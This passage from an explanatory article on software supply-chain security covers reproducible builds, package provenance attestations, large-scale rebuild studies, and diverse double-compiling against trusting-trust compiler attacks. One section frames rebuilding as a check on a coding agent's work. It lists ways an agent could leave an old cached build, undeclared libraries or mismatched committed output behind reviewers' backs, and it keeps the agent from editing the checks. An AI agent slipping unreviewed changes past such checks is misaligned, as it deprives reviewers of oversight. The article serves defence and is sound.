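| Distribution's machine adds "tabs", using the date of the source | "trim tabs wed" | 6614 |

The first two programs would format files identically, but their hashes differ. Once both builders use Wednesday's date, they both get 9572.

The last row shows why harmless differences are worth removing. If someone compromises the distribution's build machine and adds "tabs" to the program, its hash becomes 6614, which doesn't match the outsider's 9572 and so reveals the change. Without the fixed date, the hashes would differ whether or not anyone had tampered with the program, so people would soon ignore the mismatch.

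### Debian's rule for its next release

Debian assembles each release in a collection called testing. A new version of a package enters testing only after automated checks. On 10 May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian must now ship reproducible packages. Since the previous day, Debian's software had blocked new packages from entering testing if they could not be reproduced. It had also blocked updates that would make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible.

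The rule is less strict than the announcement might suggest. Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible can stay for now. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) explains that Debian does not yet consider this fault serious enough to remove them automatically. The release team can also exempt particular packages or ignore results for some types of processor. In May, it exempted the small packages that Debian's installer uses. A maintainer who wants an exception must file a request explaining why she can't fix the problem, according to a follow-up message from Gevers.

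Debian has had a policy since 2017 that packages should be reproducible. Levsen argues that reaching 100% reproducibility is now a political decision rather than a technical one. The next release, codenamed forky, will still include some unreproducible packages, but he suggested that the release after it should aim to have none in its main collection.

### Why forky has two figures

People sometimes describe forky as about 98% reproducible and sometimes as about 95%. Both figures are correct, but they come from different tests.

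The higher figure comes from rebuilding the packages that Debian actually distributes, in the environment recorded in each buildinfo file. Levsen's figures for May 2026 were 98.3% for packages that work on any processor and 97.2% for those built for ordinary 64-bit PCs. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, published by It's FOSS that month, reported that 23,731 processor-independent packages matched and 414 did not.

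The lower figure comes from a stress test in which Debian's testers build each package twice, in environments they deliberately make different. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe more than 30 variations, including the computer's name, its language and a clock set 18 months ahead. A package passes only if the two results match. According to Reproducible Builds, 95.2% of forky's packages for ordinary PCs passed in May 2026, rising to 95.4% by June.

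The stress test also counts packages that fail to build. In May, 35,675 of 37,469 packages matched, 1,279 did not, 376 failed to build, and the rest were left out for other reasons. About 96.5% of the packages that completed both builds therefore matched. Counting only these packages removes part of the gap, and the varied environments probably account for much of the rest. The two tests also group packages differently, so a difference of about a percentage point between them means little.

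Only the higher figure bears directly on whether somebody has tampered with Debian's packages. The stress test compares two builds that the testers made themselves, neither of which is the file that users download, so its result would be the same if an attacker took over Debian's official build machines. Reproducible Builds' May 2026 report makes this point about the newer system, which compares its rebuilds with the official files. The stress test is still useful for finding packages that depend on incidental details of the build environment, before those details prevent somebody else from checking them.

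Even when a high percentage of a computer's packages are reproducible, many can remain unchecked, and an attacker needs only one. Levsen gives the example of a machine with 2,268 installed packages, of which 97.35% were reproducible and 60 were not.

### An independent check of Go

Go, a programming language developed mainly by Google, shows what reproducible builds can achieve when a language's developers plan for them. Go's tools can automatically download a newer version of the Go toolchain, which includes the compiler, and use it to build a project. This is convenient, but an attacker who compromised Google could use it to deliver harmful code to many developers.

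Since version 1.21, Go's developers have made every toolchain reproducible and published its hash in a public log. Google checks the builds itself, but that would not reassure anyone who distrusted Google. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds*, Ayer (2025) describes a service he runs to rebuild each new toolchain and compare the result with the log. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since version 1.21.0, for every operating system and type of processor.

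Google had accidentally used the wrong setting when building one version for a type of ARM processor, so Ayer had to use the same setting to get a match. The macOS toolchains also contain signatures that nobody else can reproduce, because they are made with Google's private key, and his service removes them before comparing. A comparison doesn't cover anything the checker removes first, and Ayer did not at first understand the code that removes the signatures, so he could not rule out that it might also remove a backdoor. He later studied the file format and became confident in the code.

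Ayer also considered that Google might send his service different source code than it sent everyone else. If that copy contained the same backdoor as the published program, the hashes would match even though other people were reading clean source. He therefore publishes the hash of each source archive he builds, so that others can confirm they have the same one.

### When old software can no longer be rebuilt

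A successful rebuild may not be repeatable years later. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, builds apps from source and tests whether they are reproducible. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test and were published between September 2018 and February 2026.

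They built 15,831 of the versions, or 83.7%. Of those, 94% still matched the original exactly, so about 79% of all the versions could still be verified. The main obstacle was completing the build, which failed more often for older versions. Only around half of the versions about five years old could still be tested.

Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failed builds. In these cases, the app's source still referred to a library that was no longer available where the build looked for it. In another 10% of failures, the app's own source had disappeared. Nanni and colleagues sorted the failures by searching the build logs for typical error messages and did not formally check the accuracy of this method, so the percentages are approximate.

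F-Droid also did not systematically record the environment of each build. Nanni and colleagues had to infer each environment from the publication date, using the version of Debian that F-Droid's build machines ran at the time. They might have rebuilt more apps with a better record. An ordinary user would probably have rebuilt fewer than they did, because she would not have recreated the old environments.

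Some apps could be built but no longer matched. The note-taking app Joplin probably differed because the build had picked a different version of a library. This is the same problem as a version range that brings in new code after a review. A mismatch that appears years later could also be a sign of tampering, but it is hard to tell without the original libraries.

Software that can be rebuilt doesn't always produce an identical result. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) found that almost all packages in the Nix collection could be rebuilt, even those from the early years. Far fewer of the early packages matched exactly, and the share that matched reached 93% only in 2024. F-Droid preserves build environments much less carefully than Nix, and its old apps are harder to rebuild, but most of those that build do match.

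Nanni and colleagues recommend archiving the source of the app and every dependency, and recording the exact environment. Rebuilding soon after the review, while everything is still available, is also sensible for a team that wants to check an agent's work. However, an early match can hide a dependency on outside files. Reproducible Builds' May report says that Arch Linux's rebuild service had confirmed the text-search program grep, but another person's rebuild did not match because the build downloaded translations from a website and these had changed.

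### What a match proves

A match proves that the stated source, environment and instructions produce the published file. It rules out changes made to the file after the build, and anything the original build machine added but the rebuilder's did not. A user benefits only if the file she installs has the same hash.

Matching builds do not show that the source is safe, because both builders will compile any harmful code it contains. Reproducible Builds lists ensuring that source code has no backdoors among the problems it does not try to solve.

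A match also does not show that the builders used the source people reviewed. Two people who built the compromised XZ Utils release archive in the same environment could have produced identical libraries, both with the backdoor, although the Git repository lacked the instructions that activated it. In January 2026, a Debian developer told colleagues that for about 8% of the original source archives in Debian's development version, nobody could yet prove that they matched those published by the software's developers. Most of these differences may be harmless, but reproducible builds do not check for them. In March, Giraud announced on Debian's news page that a service called Debaudit was available to check this earlier step.

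The builders may also share a compromised tool. Reproducible Builds' *Why reproducible builds?* recounts how malware called XcodeGhost spread in 2015 through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. If two developers had used the same altered copy, their apps could have matched even though both contained the malware. A rebuild with a genuine copy would have exposed the difference. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, note that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing.

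Copying the original environment closely makes an honest build more likely to match, but it also means using the same compiler and sharing any fault in it. Adding rebuilders does not help if they all follow the same record. The compiler's source may be clean even though its binary is compromised, and detecting that requires a different test.

A mismatch between builds proves less than a match, because it usually has a harmless cause, such as a different build date. Developers of some kinds of software, including Python packages, therefore also use weaker tests that ignore certain differences.

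### Rebuilding an agent's work

The most useful starting point for checking an agent's work is the commit that the reviewer approved. Someone other than the agent builds that commit on a clean machine and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the program the team intends to release. If any part of the program came from somewhere else, the hashes should differ.

In the earlier cache example, the developer approved "trim" but received an old program built from "trim tabs". A rebuild from the approved commit would expose this if it did not use the same cache. The rebuild could also expose an undeclared library that the agent had installed on the developer's machine, if the library affected the program.

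Some projects keep build output in the repository next to the source, as is common for GitHub Actions components written in JavaScript. An agent that edits the source often regenerates the output too, and a reviewer can't reasonably be expected to read thousands of lines of compressed code. In its April 2026 report, Reproducible Builds describes a project, maintained by Eric Cornelissen, that rebuilds such files for published components and compares them bit by bit with the copies in the repository. A team could run the same check on every pull request, and if the files match, reviewers can concentrate on the source.

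| What the agent left behind | Would rebuilding the reviewed commit expose it? |
|---|---|
| An old or altered program in a build cache | Yes, if the rebuild does not use that cache |
| Committed build output that does not match its source | Yes, if the rebuild generates that file again |
| An undeclared library or setting on the developer's machine | Yes, if it changes the output |
| A harmful line in the source or a build script | No, because both builds include it |
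| A harmful dependency pinned by hash | No, because both builds use it |
| A Git hook or editor task | No, unless it changes the output |

The cases in the last three rows still depend on review or on limits to what can run. If the project names a dependency by a movable tag, the hashes would probably differ if the tag moved between the two builds, but they would match if it moved before both.

Because a build can run the project's own code, the clean machine should be a sandbox without valuable passwords or keys. The agent should not be able to write to this machine, or to change the comparison instructions in the same pull request that the comparison checks. The agent's edits to the recorded environment also need review, because a rebuild will use whichever compiler or container image is listed there.

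An agent can also make a build unreproducible by accident. A developer might ask it to show more information in a program's help text, and it might add the build date. The feature would work and the tests would pass, but every later comparison of two builds would fail. Debian's rule against making a reproducible package unreproducible would also suit an ordinary software team. The team can build each pull request twice and reject it if the results differ, while the change is still small and the cause is easy to find.

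The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, has a similar requirement for releases. If a project wants its CI service to build and sign them, the builds must be reproducible. The project must document how and when somebody independently rebuilds and verifies the files, and must do this for every release.

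## Verifying published packages by rebuilding them

Debian builds its own packages and records how it did so, which gives an outsider a good starting point for a rebuild. Most packages on npm and PyPI have no such record, because their maintainers build them and upload only the result. An outsider has to work out what the maintainer did before she can repeat the build.

A recorded hash does not link a package to any source code, so a reviewer could approve a new version's source while the package contained something else. This problem affects anyone who reviews an agent's work, since agents often add and update packages. According to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), attackers seldom alter an npm package's source directly, and more often steal a maintainer's credentials and publish a malicious version.

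### What an outsider has to find out

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verifiable packages from reproducible ones. Tests of reproducibility assume that the build's inputs are known. A package is verifiable if someone who has only the published file can find those inputs and use them to make an equivalent copy. A reproducible build can therefore be impossible to check, because nobody outside the project knows how to repeat it.

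Suppose an outsider wants to check the latest version of the formatter tidy on PyPI. She has the wheel, and its description links to a Git repository. She needs to know which commit the maintainer built and, if the repository holds several packages, which folder. She also needs to know the build tool and its exact version, the versions of everything it used, and any commands the maintainer ran beforehand. If she gets one of these wrong, an untouched package may look altered.

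### What a provenance attestation records

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source and build process that produced a file. On npm, attestations draw on three projects. in-toto defines the format. Under its *Statement layer specification*, each attestation lists the files it covers by name and hash, and identifies the type of claim it makes about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a claim about a build should contain and how well the build service must protect it. Sigstore provides the signatures and a public log of them.

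To get an attestation, a maintainer has to build the package on a supported CI service. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The CI service gives the build job a token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate containing this information.
3. The job uses the certificate to sign the attestation, and Sigstore enters it in a public log that makes later tampering visible.
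4. npm publishes the attestation with the package.

A user can then open the package's page and follow links to the source commit, the workflow file and the CI run, as npm's *Viewing package provenance* shows. The table lists the main fields in SLSA's format, with examples for tidy.

| Field | Example for tidy | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered | The wheel's name and hash | Required |
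| Type of build | A GitHub Actions workflow | Required |
| Settings chosen by the user | The repository and branch | Certain to be complete only at SLSA's Level 3 |
| Settings chosen by the build service | The type of machine | Optional |
| Dependencies | The source commit and the packages that the build downloaded | Best effort |
| Build service | GitHub's own machines | Required, and users must trust it to have recorded the rest accurately |

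The incomplete list of dependencies is a problem for anyone repeating the build, because the output may depend on a version that the attestation omits. The format also does not directly record what a build took from a cache, so an old or altered cache entry could change the package without appearing in the attestation.

SLSA grades builds by how hard their records are to falsify. At Level 1 the record exists, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it, which protects against changes made after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key inaccessible to the build's own commands.

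In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and published 84 malicious npm package files with valid attestations. The attestations accurately named the repository, workflow and build service, so a user who checked all three would have noticed nothing wrong (SLSA, 2026). npm's attestations reach SLSA Level 2, and a Level 3 build service would have blocked this particular attack. If the packages were reproducible, an independent rebuild from the recorded commit would also have exposed it.

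OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* warns that an attestation does not make a package trustworthy, and that users still have to follow its links and judge what they find. SLSA's current version also has separate levels for source code. A record under these levels can show whether a commit met the project's review rules, but not whether a person read the change.

Few packages have attestations. Solarin and colleagues found them for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,198 of the most widely used Java packages on the Maven Central registry in October 2024 and found SLSA attestations for two. When a package has no attestation, a verifier has to search for its source.

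### Rebuilding 34,005 packages

Solarin and colleagues measured how often such a search succeeds without human help. They took the latest version of 34,005 packages from the npm, PyPI, Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby) registries. They sampled packages with and without attestations separately, because a simple random sample would have contained too few attested ones.

Their verification pipeline first looks for the source commit. It uses an attestation if there is one, or a commit recorded inside the package. If it finds neither, it looks for a Git tag matching the package's version, then for a commit made around the upload date that mentions the version. As a last resort, it takes the latest commit on the main branch before the upload.

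The pipeline then identifies the project's build tools, installs them and runs the registry's standard build commands. It does not rerun the maintainer's workflow, partly because an attacker might have compromised it. Finally, it compares the rebuilt package with the published one and reports the strictest level at which they match.

| Level of equivalence | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
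| Identical bytes | The whole package | Nothing |
| Identical contents | Every file inside the package | File times, order, permissions and compression |
| Identical code | Everything outside a fixed list of exceptions | Documentation, generated metadata and similar details |
| Same behaviour | What the program does | The code itself |

Solarin and colleagues did not test for the same behaviour, because programs that judge this can be wrong. They counted a package as verified if it reached any of the other levels. The next table gives the results for packages without attestations, 4,500 from each registry. The last column is the product of the two before it.

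| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Verified, as a share of completed rebuilds | Verified, as a share of all sampled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | About 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | About 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |

The pipeline verified between 53% and 87% of the rebuilds it completed, but only about a quarter of the npm packages it attempted. These figures exclude packages with no usable link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. However, a verifier with better search methods or more knowledge of individual projects could verify more of the attempted packages.

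When the pipeline built each package twice, the two results were byte-for-byte identical in at least 93% of cases on every registry, so random variation was not the main difficulty. For packages without attestations, the most common failure was that the pipeline could not find the source commit. Crates.io did best partly because many Rust packages contain a record of their source commit.

Packages with attestations did much better. On npm, the pipeline completed 72.4% of their rebuilds and verified 73.2% of those. But when Solarin and colleagues ran the same packages again without the attestations, the results hardly changed. Using the attestations added 3.6 percentage points to the share of all sampled packages verified on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on Crates.io, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Most of the advantage therefore came from how these projects build and release their software.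 Persuading other projects to add attestations may do little for verification unless their build practices also improve.

### Why the copies differ

To learn why some rebuilt packages did not match exactly, Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages with attestations. They used a coding agent to suggest causes and test each one by correcting it and rebuilding the package. This method can show that a correction helps, but not that it addresses the only cause. Three kinds accounted for 61% of the 185 causes they identified: different versions of build tools or dependencies, changes that the CI workflow made to the source, and extra files that the workflow generated.

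The maintainer of the Python package tidesurf, for example, built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python into C. The project did not pin this version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C files even though nothing in the repository had changed.

Sometimes the attestation points to the wrong commit. Some release workflows start from one commit, save a new version number in a second, and publish the package from the second, but the attestation may record only the first. Dietrich and colleagues encountered this with the Python package freezegun, where a tool that followed the attestation for version 1.5.2 built version 1.5.1 instead.

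Solarin and colleagues tried rerunning the maintainer's whole workflow for 210 packages, but this improved the result for only five. One of the five became an exact match; its workflow had pinned a version of the build tools that the pipeline had guessed wrongly. They conclude that CI services should record the build environment and include the record in the package, much as Debian does with its buildinfo files.

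Maintainers' choice of tools also made a large difference, while a package's size, age and popularity mattered little. Many wheels rebuilt with the build tool hatchling matched the published wheels in their bytes or contents, but wheels rebuilt with older Python build methods rarely matched at any level. Packages with compiled code were hard to verify because their contents depend on the compiler and the type of machine.

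### Rebuilding as a public service

*Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced a Google project that rebuilds popular packages from npm, PyPI and Crates.io, so users do not have to rebuild every package themselves. OSS Rebuild works out how to build a package, rebuilds it, and compares the result with the published copy after removing known harmless differences from both. If they match, it publishes the build instructions and its own SLSA attestation. Where the automatic method fails, people can write the instructions by hand.

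An attestation from OSS Rebuild is stronger evidence than one from the maintainer's CI service, because it reports the result of a second build. It also requires no work from the maintainer and can cover packages published years ago. Users have to trust Google to run the comparison properly, unless they follow the published instructions and repeat the build.

Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own pipeline on 600 popular packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already supported. Their pipeline verified 331 (55%) and OSS Rebuild verified 158 (26%). The biggest gap was among the 100 unsupported Rust packages, where the pipeline verified 74 and OSS Rebuild verified none. On supported npm packages, OSS Rebuild verified more, 46% against the pipeline's 39%, because its build instructions suit packages that transform their source heavily.

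The researchers compared their own pipeline with a single version of OSS Rebuild that they had set up themselves, so a different configuration might have narrowed the gap. Thirty-nine percent of the packages were not verified by either tool. If a rebuilding service has no result for a package, we can infer very little about whether the package is safe.

### Comparing Python releases

Dietrich and colleagues tested OSS Rebuild and Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle, on popular packages from PyPI. They began with 12,180 releases and removed 1,731 that contained compiled parts. They then used both tools to try to rebuild the remaining 10,449, which they call pure-Python releases.

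| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0% of 10,449 attempted) | 5,908 (56.5% of 10,449 attempted) |
| Identical bytes | 1,092 (15.4% of 7,106 rebuilt) | 1,131 (19.1% of 5,908 rebuilt) |
| Source matched | 5,960 (83.9% of 7,106 rebuilt) | 5,541 (93.8% of 5,908 rebuilt) |
| Source matched and packages equivalent | 3,588 (60.2% of 5,960 with matching source) | 4,374 (78.9% of 5,541 with matching source) |

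Dietrich and colleagues checked the source by comparing the Python files in each published wheel with those in the commit the tool had chosen, ignoring comments and formatting. They looked for equivalent packages only among releases that passed this check, so the 60.2% and 78.9% cannot be compared directly with the 15.4% and 19.1%. Equivalent packages make up 50.5% of all rebuilt releases for Macaron and 74.0% for OSS Rebuild, or 34.3% and 41.9% of the 10,449 releases attempted.

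Many of the failures have more to do with the tools than with the packages. Macaron could not identify the source repository in 41.9% of its failed rebuilds. OSS Rebuild failed on 343 releases because it searched the wheel for a folder using a slightly different spelling of the package's name. For the 5,066 releases that both tools rebuilt, they chose the same repository and commit 96.3% of the time.

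The looser comparison uses a program called daleq4py, which turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as a file's hash or a metadata value. It applies written rules to remove or rewrite facts that should not affect how the package behaves, then compares the two lists. The program records the rules it applied, so an engineer can see why it accepted a difference.

Much of the variation is in metadata. A wheel contains the name of the tool that built it and a list of hashes of its own files. If the rebuilder uses a newer version of the tool, the name changes, and so does the hash of the file containing the name. The program ignores the name if the tool is on a trusted list. It also ignores the list of hashes, because it calculates the hashes itself.

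The toy hash from earlier sections shows the effect. Here tidy's code is the word "trim", and the package also contains the name of its build tool, either "red" or "blue".

| Package | Contents | Hash of everything | Hash without the tool's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the maintainer | "trim red" | 4767 | 3410 |
| Rebuilt by an outsider | "trim blue" | 8380 | 3410 |
| Published after tampering | "trim tabs red" | 1809 | 3472 |

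Like the build date in the earlier example, the tool's name causes a mismatch between unaltered packages. Once the rule removes the name, those packages match and the altered one still differs. But the rule has to be narrow, because if it removed everything after the first word, all three packages would have the hash 3410 and the tampering would go undetected.

### Explained differences or identical bytes

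The main practical argument for accepting explained differences is that it reduces false alarms. In Dietrich and colleagues' data, about four in five rebuilt wheels differed from the published ones. If a registry raised an alert for each, engineers would soon stop investigating and might miss the one that mattered. The rules leave fewer cases to investigate, and those are more likely to deserve attention.

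Looser comparisons also let a rebuilder deliberately use different tools from those used for the published package. If the two packages still contain the same code, that code's behavior is less likely to come from a fault in either tool.

The argument for requiring identical bytes is simplicity. Anyone can compare two hashes, and nobody has to decide which differences are harmless. A user can also compare the hash of the file on her own computer with the hashes several rebuilders got. If their copies differ slightly from hers, she must run the looser comparison herself or trust someone else's.

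The rules can also be wrong. Dietrich and colleagues designed theirs to preserve behaviour, but they checked this by careful reading and have no machine-checked proof. Solarin and colleagues accept that their list of exceptions may be too permissive. They treat matching code as evidence that a package came from its source, but do not claim that every difference is safe. Their exceptions for Python include a generated file that holds the version number. Because this file is itself Python code, a cautious verifier would still inspect it.

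A strict requirement can also drive improvement, as Debian's rule for new packages is meant to do. If verifiers permanently excuse a difference, the build tool's developers have less reason to remove it. But Debian controls the machines that build its packages. A registry that suddenly demanded identical bytes would reject most of its current packages, and many maintainers could not comply without changing their build tools.

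For public packages, it therefore makes sense to accept explained differences for now, as long as each result includes the level of match and the rules used to determine it. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries start by publishing results and warnings, then expect stricter matches from popular or security-sensitive packages. A team that builds its own software can choose and pin its tools, so it has much less reason to accept anything short of identical bytes.

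Either kind of match makes an agent's dependency update easier to review. If a rebuilder has linked the old and new packages to their source commits, the reviewer can read what changed between those commits.

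## Compromised compilers and diverse double-compiling

Rebuilding a package does not reveal a compromised compiler that all the builders share. Two methods address this problem. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to test whether a compiler's binary matches its source. A bootstrappable build starts from a program small enough for a person to check, rather than from a ready-made compiler.

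### Thompson's argument

Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. They need a working compiler to build a new version, and usually use the previous version's binary. Each binary therefore descends from a long line of earlier ones.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained that a compiler binary can inherit something its source does not show. His harmless example was the new-line character, which a computer stores as a number. The C compiler's source refers to this character only by a symbol, so the number has to come from the binary that compiles the source, which got it from the binary before it. Somebody had to supply the number once, but someone reading the current source will not find it.

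In a trusting-trust attack, a compromised compiler binary adds unwanted code to some of the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The compiler's source stays clean, so reviewers who read all of it find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from that source does not remove the unwanted code, because the compromised binary does the recompiling and adds the code again.

Thompson chose a compiler for his demonstration, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode. He expected such faults to be harder to find at lower levels of the machine.

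Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system. His own version reached another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, but he never released it outside the labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports Thompson's 2021 account that a bug made the compromised compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed this and experimented until the attack stopped working, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood what had happened.

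Other accounts of the complete attack are rare. Wheeler's page repeats an anecdote from a programmer who spent weeks tracing strange behaviour to a compiler that a former graduate student had altered. The small number of known cases suggests that the attack is uncommon, but a successful one would be very hard to notice.

### How diverse double-compiling works

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested the basic idea of DDC in a short message in 1998. David A. Wheeler worked it out in a conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), and extended it in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

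Two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, so comparing their outputs directly is of little use. But if both compilers work correctly, the two programs they produce will behave the same way. If the program is itself a compiler, its two builds will therefore produce identical files when each compiles the same source, even if the builds themselves differ in almost every byte.

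The dissertation uses this notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The binary of the compiler under test |
| sA | The source that cA is supposed to come from |
| sP | The source of the parent, the compiler that is supposed to have built cA |
| cT | The binary of the trusted compiler |
| c(s, x) | The result of compiling source s with compiler x |

DDC consists of two compilations and a comparison:

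1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
2. Compile the source of the compiler under test with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Check whether stage2 and cA are identical, bit for bit.

The binary under test does not run in either compilation. If somebody has compromised it, the compromise cannot affect stage2.

The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. Many developers also rebuild a new compiler with itself before releasing it, so that the released binary benefits from the compiler's own improvements. In that case sP and sA are the same. The 2005 paper covers only these self-built compilers. The dissertation allows any parent, so its version can also handle a loop, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java, each built with the other.

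Wheeler recommends a regeneration check before DDC. The tester repeats the build that supposedly produced cA and checks whether the result is cA again. If it is not, the tester does not yet control everything that affects the output, and DDC would fail for the same reason. Wheeler found that this happens often, because many organisations do not record enough about how they built a compiler. The check cannot replace DDC, because a compromised compiler can also regenerate itself.

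### One compiler that matches and one that does not

Suppose the compiler under test is the red compiler from the earlier cache example, whose source is the word "red", and that it built itself. In this toy world, two words describe a compiler's binary. The first is its source, which determines how it behaves. The second is the style of its machine code, which depends on the compiler that built it. The binary of a red compiler built by a red compiler is therefore "red red".

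The blue compiler is the trusted one. A compromised copy of the red compiler contains the extra word "trap" and adds it whenever it compiles the red compiler's source. The numbers come from the same toy hash as before.

| Step | Honest copy | Compromised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary under test, cA | "red red", 8944 | "red trap red", 1699 |
| Regeneration check, using cA | "red red", 8944 | "red trap red", 1699 |
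| Stage 1, using the blue compiler | "red blue", 7867 | "red blue", 7867 |
| Stage 2, using the result of stage 1 | "red red", 8944 | "red red", 8944 |
| Does stage 2 match cA? | Yes | No |

Both copies pass the regeneration check. Anyone who tried to verify the compromised copy by rebuilding it with the same compiler would get 1699 twice and conclude that nothing was wrong.

The blue compiler generates code in its own style, so stage 1 produces "red blue", whose hash matches neither copy. But "red blue" behaves as the red source specifies, so it generates code in the red style. Compiling the red source with it in stage 2 produces "red red", which matches the honest copy but not the compromised one.

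If the blue compiler had the same compromise, it would add "trap" in stage 1. Stage 2 would then produce "red trap red", which matches the compromised copy, so the test would wrongly pass it.

### The assumptions behind a match

DDC depends on several conditions:

- The trusted compiler, the machine it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that would change the result of this test.
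- The tester must have genuine copies of cA, sA and sP.
- The trusted compiler must interpret the parent's source correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that the source uses.
- The compiler that sP describes must be deterministic, so that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- Settings, libraries and anything else that affects the output must be equivalent to those of the original build.

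Wheeler's dissertation contains three formal proofs, which he produced with an automatic theorem prover and checked with a separate program. The first shows that if stage2 equals cA and the proof's assumptions hold, cA corresponds exactly to its source. The second shows that stage2 and cA are equal under normal conditions, when nobody has tampered with the compilers. The third makes the second easier to apply when another compiler, the "grandparent", built the parent.

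The second proof assumes determinism, but the first does not. A compiler whose output varies can therefore cause a false alarm, but this alone does not make a match unsound. A mismatch means only that at least one assumption is false, and the tester has to find out which.

The trusted compiler has to be free of the compromise, but it can be poor in most other respects. It can be slow, produce slow programs or generate code for a different type of processor. It needs to compile only one program, the parent, so it can lack features that ordinary users need. It could even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. A simple compiler is often a good choice because people can check it more thoroughly, perhaps with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly.

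These weaknesses are one reason not to use the trusted compiler for everything. Another is that developers would then depend entirely on that compiler. With DDC, an attacker has to compromise both compilers in a compatible way. The defender can also choose the second compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several others, or write a new one.

Wheeler suggests using a compiler written by different developers, running it on a different operating system and processor, or using one older than the compiler under test. An attacker could hardly have prepared an old compiler to recognise a program that did not yet exist. The old compiler should come from protected original media, since somebody could have altered a copy found online.

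Research on independently written software seems to count against this reliance on diversity. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts that DDC would miss an error if both compilers mistranslated the source in the same way. He replies that DDC is meant to detect a deliberate, self-perpetuating change, which is very unlikely to appear in both compilers by accident. The compilers also have to agree only on the source files in the test. This is a good answer for attacks, but a match is weaker evidence against ordinary compiler bugs.

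A match also does not show that the compiler is harmless, because its source may specify unwelcome behaviour. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that, as users discovered in 2016, added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. DDC would not normally detect this kind of behaviour, but after a match, people can look for it by reading the source, which is much easier than reading machine code.

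### Wheeler's demonstrations and a later use

For the 2005 paper, Wheeler tested TinyCC, a small C compiler, using the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) as the trusted compiler. TinyCC passed the regeneration check, but the first DDC result did not match.

After much effort, Wheeler found two benign causes of the mismatch. TinyCC mishandled one kind of number conversion in its own source, so a TinyCC compiled with TinyCC sometimes produced longer instructions than one compiled with GCC, although they had the same effect. TinyCC also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two bytes varied. After he changed the source to avoid both problems, the hashes of the compiler and its supporting library matched.

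The test showed that DDC works on a real compiler and can reveal small faults that ordinary use would miss. The test is weaker evidence that this copy of TinyCC was uncompromised, because Wheeler had also used GCC to build the first TinyCC in the series. If GCC had been compromised to target TinyCC, it could have affected both sides of the comparison.

In his dissertation, Wheeler also applied diverse double-compiling (DDC) to a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC. DDC detected the corrupted compiler. GCC was harder, and many attempts that he and a colleague expected to work failed before one succeeded. This shows that DDC can be applied to a large compiler, but also that the first mismatch is likely to be a false alarm.

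Wheeler knows of at least one later use of diverse double-compiling, on GNU Mes, a small program that includes a C compiler. Developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC. They later added a test with TinyCC, and the result was identical every time. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the three distributions share many components and all three used some version of GCC.

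Wheeler does not expect most people to run DDC themselves. A widely trusted organisation could test each release of a compiler and publish the hashes of the binaries that pass. If a coding agent installed or updated a compiler, the team could compare its hash with the published one in seconds. A result for one release does not carry over to the next, so he advises repeating the test for every release, or at regular intervals if that is impractical.

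### Bootstrappable builds

DDC checks an existing compiler binary. The other remedy is to build a new one without relying on any large binary. A bootstrappable build starts from a very small program, called the seed, and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. That tool builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler.

Most Linux distributions have not worked this way. Debian, for example, traditionally built each new GCC with the GCC from its previous release, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains. Nobody can read all the binaries in such a series, and many may no longer exist.

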